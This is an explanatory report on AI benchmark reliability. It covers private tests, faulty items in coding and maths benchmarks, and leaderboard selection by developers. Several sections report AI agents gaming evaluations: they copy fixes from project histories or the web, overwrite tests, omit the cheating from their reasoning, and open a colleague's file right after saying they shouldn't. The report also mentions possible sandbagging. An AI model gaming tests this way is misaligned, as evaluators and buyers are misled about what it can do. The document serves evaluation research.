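The private column comes from *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' description of its methods. The two widest gaps are on tests that are not private. HLE-Diamond is a refined selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which developers had long been able to train on. If Kimi's developer trained on that exam, the training didn't help much.

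These two tests also account for about 6.9 points of the 12-point overall gap. Opus 5.5 is 31 points ahead of Kimi on HLE-Diamond, which has 10% of the weight, and 25 points ahead on Terminal-Bench-Science, which has 15% (31 × 0.10 + 25 × 0.15 ≈ 6.9).

Results on one public test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, do fit the theory of tuning. Kimi K3.1 Pro leads all models on it with 67%, and in the *Benchleaking* study its outputs sometimes included the benchmark's hidden rules. Terminal-Bench-Science is also public, but it is newer, so developers have had less time to tune to it.

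Artificial Analysis also changed the tasks, their difficulty and their weights. The new index no longer includes GDPval-AA, a coding test called SciCode or a test of reading long documents. The company also dropped 30 of the 70 questions in the physics test CritPt because seven frontier models had solved them on all five attempts. If two models both solve those 30, removing them multiplies the gap between their scores by 70/40, or 1.75. The 27-point gap in the table would then have been about 15 points on the full set.

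Differences also grew between effort settings of the same model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 10 points more at its highest setting than at its lowest on the old index, and 20 points more on the new one. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the difference rose from 20 points to 29. Training is the same at both settings, so the new index seems to spread scores out for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Growth by a factor of 1.5 to 2 would turn a 3-point gap into about 5 or 6 points, not 12. This comparison is rough because effort may matter more on some tasks than others.

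A fairer check would compare the same models' scores on public and private questions of equal difficulty. Artificial Analysis has published a new sample of AA-Omniscience questions, chosen so that models' results on it match their results on the private questions. If a future model does much better on the public sample than on the private questions, it has probably trained on that sample. This check won't catch a developer that has also collected the private questions, because both scores would rise.

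### The price of secrecy

Outsiders can't check the questions in a private test. Programmers found broken items in SWE-bench Verified by reading the bug reports and the hidden tests, but only Artificial Analysis could have found the ambiguous and incorrect questions it corrected in AA-Omniscience. FrontierMath contained faulty problems too, and most mathematicians had no chance to spot them before Epoch corrected the set. A developer that disputes a low score also can't point to the questions it thinks are wrong.

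Readers also have to trust the organisation that holds the questions, which may work with the companies it ranks. Artificial Analysis announced in November 2026 that it had partnered with Google DeepMind to launch one of DeepMind's benchmarks. Cognition, which created FrontierCode, sells its own coding agent. These ties don't show that either company favours anyone, but a sceptical reader can't rerun a secret test to check, as they could with a public one.

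## Faulty questions and faulty grading

Outsiders can't find mistakes in a secret test, and even in a public test mistakes can go unnoticed for a long time. In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI re-examined three benchmarks whose scores developers had been quoting when they launched models. They found faults in at least a sixth of the items in SWE-bench Verified, about 30% in SWE-bench Pro and 42% in FrontierMath.

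### Five kinds of fault

When the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. A wrong key can also reward memorisation, because a model that has seen it will repeat the mistake. In coding benchmarks, hidden tests serve as the answer key and can be wrong in the same way. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* (2026) describes an item from the OpenLibrary project in which the instructions call for one space but the hidden test expects two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

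An ambiguously worded question has two reasonable readings, but the answer key accepts only one. A good model may happen to pick the intended reading, so ambiguity lowers scores on average without making the question impossible.

Some tests require details that the instructions never mention. OpenAI gives an example from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. A user complained that the class diagrams pylint draws leave out type information written in the code. The programmer who fixed this added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name gets no credit, because the tests fail with an import error.

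Other tests check features that the task description doesn't mention. In an item from the algebra library sympy, a user reported that `nthroot_mod`, a function that solves equations of the form xⁿ = a (mod p), misses the root 0 when a is a multiple of p. The human programmer fixed this and two other problems in one change, which also made the function work when p is not prime. The tests cover all three problems, but the model sees only the report about the missing root. OpenAI's models often fixed that problem but failed the tests for the other two.

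These four faults mostly lower scores, while tests that are too weak raise them. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks built in much the same way as SWE-bench. One model's patch for the data library pandas passed every test even though it ignored an option called `into`. The researchers showed that 26% of the 1,854 different patches that passed broke something that had worked before, and they couldn't determine whether another 37% were correct. A small model with 9 billion parameters wrote these patches, so the share of passing patches that break something would probably be lower for a frontier model.

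According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch leaves out 16 of the benchmark's 500 items because they don't run reliably on its computers, for example when a test needs network access. OpenAI used only 477 items for GPT-5.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI ran its older o3 model 64 times on the benchmark and selected the 138 items that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each item, and another team checked every fault they reported.

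The engineers found serious faults in 82 of these 138 items (59.4%). In 49 items, the tests required unstated details. In 26, they checked features that the description didn't mention. The other seven had miscellaneous problems.

OpenAI chose items that a model had struggled with, so the figure of 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty items make up 16.4% of all 500, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

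An audit of failures is also a poor way to find weak tests, since weak tests let incorrect patches pass. OpenAI didn't audit the 362 items that o3 solved consistently. Zhang and colleagues cite a study in which stricter tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified. If that share held for a model that scored 81%, the model would have fixed only about 65% of the bugs.

Faulty items make up a larger share of a model's failures as it improves. Suppose a model can't pass any of the 82 faulty items. At a score of 40%, it fails 300 items, and 27% of them are faulty. At 80%, it fails only 100, and 82 of them are faulty. The SWE-Gym study found a similar pattern in a sample of 512 tasks. The tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a small model never solved in eight attempts, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. So the items that no model has solved,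 which look like the hardest, may instead be the most likely to be faulty.

### Scores above the ceiling

A model that fails all 82 faulty items and solves the rest scores 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. When OpenAI published its audit, the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. That left less than three points to gain, which might explain why progress had slowed.

Then in April, Anthropic reported 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, or 438 items. That is 20 above the ceiling, so Opus 4.7 must have passed at least 20 of the items that OpenAI's engineers had judged faulty.

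One explanation is that some of the items are merely hard. OpenAI itself describes them as "extremely difficult or impossible", and an item could enter the audit even if o3 had solved it in some of its 64 runs. In their study of SWE-Gym, Zhang and colleagues use a stricter definition, which doesn't count a detail such as a naming convention as missing if a programmer could infer it from the rest of the code. Some of OpenAI's 82 items might pass that standard.

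Models may also guess what the tests require. In the pylint item, the tests import `get_annotation` from a file that also contains a function called `get_visibility`, so the name fits the project's style. OpenAI admits that some models might come up with it. Following a project's conventions is a useful skill, but guessing the exact name still takes some luck. To pass the sympy item, a model would have to repair parts of the function that the user hadn't complained about, which only some users would welcome.

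The explanation that would most undermine the scores is that models recalled the fixes from training. OpenAI's contamination probe showed that this was possible for at least some items, and Anthropic's checks on Opus 4.7 also flagged some items, according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026).

Each of the three explanations probably holds for some items, but outsiders can't tell how many each one covers, because OpenAI did not release its verdicts on individual items. The 20 extra items are worth four points, more than the gaps between most leading models in early 2026. A buyer can't assume those points show that Opus 4.7 is better at fixing bugs, because they might reflect better guesses or a better memory.

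### The audits of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, and its makers had tried to prevent these faults. According to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, experts added a list of requirements to each item to make clear what its tests would check for, and people reviewed the tests for relevance. The conference paper *SWE-Bench Pro* states that a professional software engineer reviewed every problem and confirmed that it was solvable.

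Datacurve, a company with a rival coding benchmark called DeepSWE, published a less flattering check of SWE-bench Pro in May 2026. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and had ten frontier model configurations attempt each task three times, producing about 900 patches per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. By its judgment, SWE-bench Pro's tests rejected correct patches 24% of the time and accepted wrong ones 8.5% of the time. The rates for DeepSWE were 1.1% and 0.3%.

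Datacurve stood to benefit from this result, and the model judge will have made some mistakes. Thirty tasks are also a small sample, regardless of how many patches the company collected for each. But OpenAI, which had no rival coding test to promote and had publicly endorsed SWE-bench Pro, came to a similar conclusion two months later.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) describes an audit of all 731 public items. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious, based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents inspected each project's code, ran the tests and studied how models had failed, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers examined each item and formed their own view before seeing the filter's analysis.

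The agents and the researcher counted 200 broken items, or 27.4% of the benchmark. The engineers counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the items were broken and withdrew its recommendation after about five months. The real share might be higher, because neither group reviewed the 445 items the filter had passed. It might be lower if reviewers found faults more readily in items they knew were suspect.

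### How high a score on SWE-bench Pro can go

The table does not subtract broken items whose tests are too weak, because a model can pass them without a proper fix. These items make up 4.1% of the benchmark by the agents' count and 9.4% by the engineers'. Subtracting them along with the other broken items would lower the ceiling to 72.6% by the agents' count and 65.9% by the engineers'.

| Review | Broken items | Mainly weak tests | Other faults | Ceiling |
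|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | about 30 | about 170 | 76.7% |
| Five engineers per item | 249 | about 69 | about 180 | 75.4% |

After this correction, the two reviews nearly agree. Most of their disagreement was about weak tests. The correction is still rough because the engineers often found several faults in one item, so an item might have weak tests for one feature and unfair tests for another.

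Datacurve's error rates lead to almost the same ceiling. Suppose a model writes a correct patch for a share t of the items. If the tests reject 24% of correct patches and accept 8.5% of wrong ones, its score will be

0.76t + 0.085(1 − t) = 0.085 + 0.675t

A perfect model (t = 1) would therefore score 76%. Faulty grading also makes models look more alike. A real ten-point difference between two models would shrink to less than seven points in their scores, because the formula multiplies every change in t by 0.675. This assumes the same error rates for both models, which would not be true if only one had memorised the fixes.

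Again, models have scored higher than should be possible. OpenAI notes that the best score on the public items rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Morph, a software vendor, lists 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 in a collection of figures from developers. If that figure is right, Opus 5.5 solved about 657 items, at least 96 more than the ceilings in the table allow, and passed more than half of the items that OpenAI's reviewers thought would reject good work.

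Guessing and recall could explain part of this, as with SWE-bench Verified. Some models also copied fixes from the projects' histories, which is why Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its coding index in June. Some late-2026 figures may also come from a second version of the benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues used in their experiments. The best result on Scale Labs' own leaderboard is 61.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, but that leaderboard doesn't include Opus 5.5.

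### Errors in FrontierMath

A program grades FrontierMath by checking for an exact answer, so unfair software tests can't cause grading errors there. But if the official answer is wrong, the program will mark every correct solution as incorrect.

Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem before it went into the benchmark. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed again and found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, Epoch tried an AI-assisted review. According to a notice in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch believed most of the flags were valid.

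The human review that followed confirmed the scale of the problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that, for the new version released on 12 June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 problems and removed seven, a total of 19 out of 50.

The Tier 4 scores from early 2026 could therefore be far too low. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 19 of the 50 problems in March, a score of 38.0%. If any correct solution to the 19 faulty problems would have been marked wrong, then the problems it solved were all among the 31 sound ones, and its score on those was 61%. This is an extreme case, since some corrections may have been minor. On the same assumption, even a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the original set, and more than a third of the problems would have seemed too hard for AI. GPT-6 Astra could score 97.6%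 in September partly because Epoch had fixed the test.

The errors seem to have distorted the models' scores more than their rankings. Scores rose when Epoch applied the corrections, but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, from the news aggregator backlist. A wrong answer key penalises every model that finds the right answer, so it lowers scores more than it changes their order.

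### Finding and repairing faulty items

Experts had checked all three benchmarks before release. For SWE-bench Verified, 93 software developers took part, and three reviewed each item. They missed many faults, probably because unfair tests are hard to spot from the one fix that passes them. A reviewer has to imagine other good fixes and work out whether the tests would accept them. An auditor with hundreds of model attempts can instead look at sensible solutions that failed and check why.

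OpenAI and Epoch both now favour audits in which models search for faults and humans make the decisions. FrontierMath is the best evidence for this approach, since human reviewers alone had put the error rate at 5%. But in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, the agents reported fewer broken items than the engineers, and their categories overlapped with the engineers' in only 74% of cases.

Zhang and colleagues go further by requiring a demonstration to back up a model's opinion. For each suspicious test in SWE-Gym, an AI agent had to write an alternative fix that followed the bug report, then run the test to see whether the fix failed. They found that 1,091 of 2,001 tasks had at least one test that rejected a reasonable fix. Someone still has to judge which fixes are reasonable. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 of the suspicious tests without knowing the models' verdicts, and in 33 cases both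 agreed that the test required something a programmer could not have known.

Auditors can then repair an item by adding the missing requirement to its description. In one task from moto, a Python project, adding one sentence raised the small model's successes from zero to seven in eight attempts. But only 184 of 588 repair attempts produced a task that passed a second audit without giving away the solution. Weak tests were also hard to fix, and the researchers' additional tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches.

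OpenAI would rather start again with items that experienced software developers write specifically for testing models. The reports and tests in SWE-bench come from people who were working together and could ask each other questions. They wrote the tests to check one particular change, so they had no reason to allow for every other way of making it. GDPval already uses purpose-written items, though OpenAI acknowledges that this approach takes a lot of resources. Such items can also have errors, as FrontierMath's did.

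Ganhotra proposes a rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for anyone who publishes scores. The trail would record how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. Publishers would also report a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. He wants the same from companies that advertise results on internal tests, such as OpenAI, which reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on a coding test called Expert-SWE.

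By this standard, both of OpenAI's audits fall short, because the company published its conclusions without its verdicts on individual items. With them, anyone who had a model's results for each item could recalculate its score on the sound ones. That would show whether Opus 4.7's 87.6% depended on faulty items. Other engineers could also challenge verdicts they disagreed with. An outside check would be particularly useful because OpenAI competes with the companies whose scores its audits call into question.

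But a model trained on a public list of what the hidden tests require could learn how to pass them. Benchmark makers could keep the list private and publish only the score on the clean items, but readers could not check that score, just as they cannot check a secret test.

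## Models that look up the answer during the test

Even a sound item that no model has trained on can give a misleading score if the model looks up the answer during the test, either on the web or in files left in the test environment. This is called answer retrieval. It differs from contamination, in which the model is exposed to the answer in its training data before the test. Testers can't remove an item from a trained model, but they can block its access to outside answers during a test. They can also check for retrieval afterward, because the harness can record every search the model makes and every file it opens.

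### Where models find the answers

Coding benchmarks built from old bugs are especially vulnerable to models looking up the answer, because the project's stored history may include the fix. A model with internet access can also find the accepted pull request or a newer release of the software.

Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) describe in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* how their company, the AI developer Poolside, found these routes one after another. Over one weekend, the SWE-bench Pro score of a model in training rose by 20%, to about 64%, with no similar jump on other benchmarks. The model had been reading the fixes in the project histories. Even without that history, agents looked for the fixes on GitHub, and when Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and the sites that distribute software packages. Reinforcement learning can strengthen this habit, since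 the model gets the same reward for passing the tests whether it wrote the fix or copied it. Researchers call this "reward hacking".

Looking up answers seemed rare in 2025. Late that year, Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the center's old test records. They found that models had succeeded by looking up solutions in at least 0.1% of runs on SWE-bench Verified and 0.3% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They separately counted tricks played on the grader, such as switching off a program's checks so that it passes. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an April 2026 audit which found that 3.4% of successful Cybench runs had used published solutions or overwritten the tests.

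### Cursor's study

In June 2026, Cursor, which sells a programming tool and trains its own coding model, reported far higher rates. Its researchers had a model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and everything the agent did, but not whether the run passed (Jain, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*). It judged that Opus 4.8 had found the fix on the web in 57% of runs and in the project's history in 9%. Of the runs that passed, 63% had retrieved the fix.

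Cursor then repeated the test with both routes closed. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, lost less than one point.

Opus 4.8 could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of the items for which it looked up the fix. In the open test, it solved about 637 of the 731 items and retrieved the fix for about 400 of those, or 63%. If it couldn't have solved any of those 400 by itself, it would have scored about 32% in the sealed test. It actually scored 73.0%, which is only about 103 fewer items than in the open test. A model may look up a fix it could have found by itself because looking it up is quicker.

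The 14.1-point drop is a better estimate of the inflation, but still a rough one. Closing the web also removes legitimate help, such as documentation, so the drop may overstate the effect of copied fixes. But Cursor still let agents reach the sites that distribute software packages, which may hold newer releases with the fix. The sealed score can also include fixes the model remembered from training.

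Looking up answers helps explain how models scored above the ceiling of about 75 to 77% that OpenAI's audit implied for SWE-bench Pro. A copied fix passes even unfair hidden tests because they were written to accept that fix. In the sealed test, Opus 4.8 fell below this ceiling.

Cursor has an interest in these results because it promotes its own benchmark, CursorBench, which is built from private code. Jain gives retrieval as one reason to prefer CursorBench. But the study also reports that Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro. The size of the drop also depends on the instructions. Models tried to look up answers more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping.

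### How far back the problem goes

Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test in several programming languages. These are the results at the highest effort setting it lists for each model:

| Model | Open | Sealed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
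| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 points |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |

Opus 4.8 scores almost 15 points higher than Opus 4.6 in the open test but 6 points higher in the sealed test, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models disappears. The ranking can also change, as GPT-5.5 scores higher than Opus 4.6 in the open test and lower in the sealed one, though both gaps are under two points.

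Another sealed test supports the finding for Opus 4.6. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) removed the later project history from SWE-bench Pro and blocked GitHub. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives Opus 4.6 a score of 56.7%, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic reported. CAIS used a different harness, so sealing may still have had some effect, but there is no sign of a large loss. GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% with OpenAI's harness, three points below OpenAI's own figure. That fits Cursor's result, although the gap could also be due to chance.

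Datacurve, whose audit also found grading errors in SWE-bench Pro, seems to contradict Cursor on Opus 4.6, but the two measured different things. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve found both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 reading the answer in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed. Cursor measured how many points the model lost when it couldn't read the answer. If Opus 4.6 could have solved three-quarters of those bugs unaided, as Opus 4.8 apparently could, losing access to the answer in 12% of runs would have lowered its score by about three points. Random variation between runs could make a true loss of three points look like less than one. Datacurve also reviewed only 90 runs per model, and 12% of that is about 11.

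Opus 4.6 therefore probably looked up some fixes but gained few points from them. Its SWE-bench scores from February 2026 need little correction for retrieval, while those of Opus 4.8 need a lot. Not every model from early 2026 gained so little, since GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 each lost about four points on SWE-bench Multilingual. A chart that combines open scores from before and after the spring of 2026 will exaggerate the improvement in coding ability.

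In June, Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro in its coding index because models were copying fixes. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex then rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73. The new test also had fewer grading errors, so copying explains only part of the change.

### A benchmark for cheating

CheatBench, which CAIS released in September 2026, measures how often agents try to cheat. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines cheating as trying to get a good result in a way that violates the user's evident expectation of honest work. Each test has a task, a clue that leads to forbidden help, and a defined act that counts as cheating. In one test, the agent has to use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken. The image file's metadata points to another file with the coordinates. The agent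 may notice the pointer, but it cheats if it opens the file to read the coordinates.

In eight of the ten categories, the score is the share of runs with at least one attempt to cheat, and in most of them even a failed attempt can count. For software engineering, the researchers used 20 items from SWE-bench Pro, left the project history and GitHub accessible, and added a sentence saying the task was a job interview test. An item counts if the agent deliberately looked for the existing fix in any recorded attempt. The tenth category, flattery, measures how far a model shifts its forecasts towards the user's opinion. The overall figure is the simple average of all ten.

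| Model | Overall | SWE-bench Pro items |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 70% | 53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% |

The overall rate is little help in correcting coding scores. GPT-6 Sol has one of the higher overall rates but never looked for a fix, while Muse Spark 1.3 has the second-lowest overall rate and looked for one on half the items. A model that looks for the fix 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of never doing so in 20 items, so zero out of 20 doesn't rule out occasional lookups. DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April, has the highest rate on these items, so its scores from open tests deserve more suspicion than those of Opus 4.6.

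The rates also depend on the test conditions. In several categories, honest work can't succeed. For example, the checker for a puzzle about counting jigsaw pieces rejects the correct count and accepts only a planted number. The researchers wanted to see what agents do when honest work keeps failing, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Averaged over the categories other than flattery, Muse Spark 1.3 cheated in 41.6% of cases with its developer's harness and 96.6% with Terminus-2.

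Adding "Don't cheat!" to the instructions cut GPT-6 Astra's overall cheating rate from 47.4% to 2.8%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 74.9% to 58.9%. Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, told IT Brew (*This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*) that such instructions can sometimes control the problem because models have become "extremely rabid instruction followers", though his results suggest that this depends heavily on the model.

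### When a model recognises the test

Some models work out that they are taking a test, which can prompt them to look for the answer. Jain describes an agent that was trying to reproduce a 2019 bug in jq, a data-processing tool. The test environment had a version of jq newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution. Models can also use what they remember from training, as when GPT-5.2 recalled Django's history and predicted what the hidden tests would check.

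Anthropic investigated this problem on BrowseComp, whose encrypted questions and answers are available online. In a revised system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports that an improved detection system found three more solutions that the model had reached in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. When several agents worked on the test together, the detection system flagged 11 answers. Anthropic blocked the leaked sources and reran those questions. The agents still got eight right, and their score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Both corrections were about a quarter of a point, far smaller than the gaps between most models, but Anthropic could correct only the cases its system caught.

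Recognizing a test could also push a score the other way. A model that suspects a test of its honesty might behave better than usual, and one that suspects a test of dangerous abilities might deliberately do badly. Phan and colleagues looked for the first effect and didn't find it. Agents cheated in 74.6% of the runs in which they said they suspected an honesty test, and in 62.3% of the others. This doesn't show that suspicion makes agents cheat more, because an agent is more likely to suspect a test after finding the bait, and an agent that hasn't found the bait has less opportunity to cheat. The researchers also can't tell when an agent suspected a test but didn't say so.

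In one run, Claude Opus 5 was designing a protein for what looked like a test for promotion. After seven failed designs, it wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's submitted work because that would misrepresent its abilities, and then immediately opened the colleague's file.

### Sealed tests and transcript review

Testers seal a test by removing the later project history before the agent starts and cutting off the network, or allowing only the sites needed to install software. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes all project history from after the bug report. Sealing is harder when the task itself needs the web. One item in Terminal-Bench 2.0 requires the agent to extract the moves from a YouTube video of someone playing the text adventure *Zork*. Adams and colleagues report that Kobe Chen and the team behind Harbor, a harness for testing agents, found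 a run in which GPT-5.4 instead searched a speedrunning site for the list of moves.

Testers can also give agents web access and check afterwards what they did. Terminal-Bench now requires a full record of every passing run on its 2.0 leaderboard, according to its *Leaderboard integrity update*. A model reviews these records, and a run scores zero if the agent found the solution online. Submitters can challenge the verdict. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes a similar rule, under which agents have internet access but score zero if they look up the original fix.

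A rule like this can give a very different result from a sealed test. If every success that Cursor's auditor flagged had scored zero, Opus 4.8 would have scored about 32%, against 73.0% in the sealed test. The lower figure penalises the model for looking up answers it didn't need, which is reasonable if the aim is to discourage cheating, but it is a poor estimate of how many bugs the model can fix. The choice of how to score cheating can also make other measurements almost useless. The research organisation METR estimates how long a task an AI agent can complete. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that METR's figure for that model ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated cheating.

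Someone has to read the test records closely, because the models' own accounts aren't enough to reveal cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a model to look for cheating in its hacking tests. All five frontier models it examined had tried to cheat, at rates ranging from 7.8% of runs (Claude Mythos Preview) to 14.1% (GPT-5.4), according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. The automatic monitor can miss cases, so the true rates may be higher. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* explains that the models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, and that when asked about it afterwards, they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI therefore has people review the records before it publishes a capability score.

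### When looking things up is fair

Programmers routinely search the web, so an agent that can't is less useful. Some benchmarks, such as BrowseComp, are designed to test search. Even on a coding test, it can be hard to distinguish research from cheating. On a Terminal-Bench task about rendering an image, Poolside's agent found a small published program that solved a similar problem and took ideas from it without copying it. Adams and colleagues decline to call this cheating, because recognising that a new problem resembles a solved one is part of a programmer's skill.

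Whether internet access is fair depends on what the score is supposed to predict. If a bug in a public library has already been fixed, most users would want an agent to find the fix online and install it. But a company that buys a coding agent mostly needs help with its own code, and nobody has published fixes for that. For this buyer, the best test would let the agent read documentation and search for similar problems but not find the solution, which is possible if the bugs come from private code.

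## How developers choose and tune the results they report

Developers can improve a model's results even when the model has not seen the test answers. They can try many versions of a model and publish only the best score, report only the benchmarks on which the model does well, or train the model to give the kind of answer that a test rewards.

### From votes to ratings

The best evidence on the first practice comes from the voting site Arena, which still went by the name LMArena in 2025.

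A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a positive strength π_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

The site estimates the models' strengths by finding the values that make the votes it received most probable. It then converts them to points on a logarithmic scale, where a given gap in points corresponds to the same expected win rate as in the Elo formula.

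Suppose model A wins 60% of its contests with B, and B wins 60% of its contests with C. A is then 1.5 times as strong as B and 2.25 times as strong as C, so it should beat C 69% of the time, even if the two have never been compared directly. A's rating is 70 points above B's and 141 points above C's.

This reasoning works only if the conditions stay the same from one contest to the next and the votes are a fair sample of how each model performs. When a developer enters several versions and publishes only the highest rating, the votes behind that rating are not a fair sample.

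### Meta's 27 private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers work at the AI company Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

Arena let developers enter unreleased versions of a model anonymously, see the results in private and publish only the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, researchers collected about 5,800 contests, including the models' answers about their identity. They counted 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image tasks.

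Developers also get data from contests. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt users send it, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from that model's contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in 34% of all contests, while the highest share for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

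Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones because users repeat themselves. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

### How much luck adds

A rating based on a limited number of votes is partly luck, so a developer that publishes the highest of several ratings tends to publish one that is too high. Suppose ten versions are equally good and their rating errors follow a normal distribution. Each version has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard errors above its true rating. The chance that all ten do so is 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%, so half the time at least one scores higher. On average, the highest of ten ratings is 1.54 standard errors above the true rating, and the highest of 27 is 2.0 above it.

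If a model wins about half its contests, its win rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points after 1,000 votes. Near a 50% win rate, one percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points, so the rating has a standard error of about 11 points. After 3,000 votes, that error falls to about 6 points.

| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | With 1,000 votes each | With 3,000 votes each |
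|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

In March 2026, first-placed Anthropic led fourth-placed OpenAI by 22 points. Luck of this size could therefore change the order at the top of the leaderboard, but it couldn't move a mediocre model up there.

Cohere tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

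### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to "The Leaderboard Illusion" Writeup* disputed most of the criticism. Its strongest point was about the claim that private testing can add 100 points. That number came from a simulation, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread between versions arbitrarily. The researchers also report the result inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. To gain 100 points from ten versions, a developer would need versions whose ratings had a standard deviation of 65 points, about six times what chance produces after 1,000 votes, so most of the gain would come from real differences in how much voters liked the versions.

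LMArena put the effect of luck at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table. It added, correctly, that the effect disappears as new votes arrive, because votes cast after the developer's choice are not biased by it. If the first 3,000 votes overrate a model by 13 points, another 3,000 will halve the error. But newspapers and investors read the rating on launch day, before those votes come in.

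LMArena replied that the margins of error for Cohere's two identical copies overlapped and that the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. This is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can publish the higher-scoring copy gains points without improving its model.

LMArena denied that it favoured large companies. It had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues count only four from Cohere, all entered for their study, but their figure leaves out models for image tasks. In its reply, LMArena didn't dispute the count of 27 for Meta. Even if the same rule applied to everyone, it gave the most help to companies with dozens of versions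 to test.

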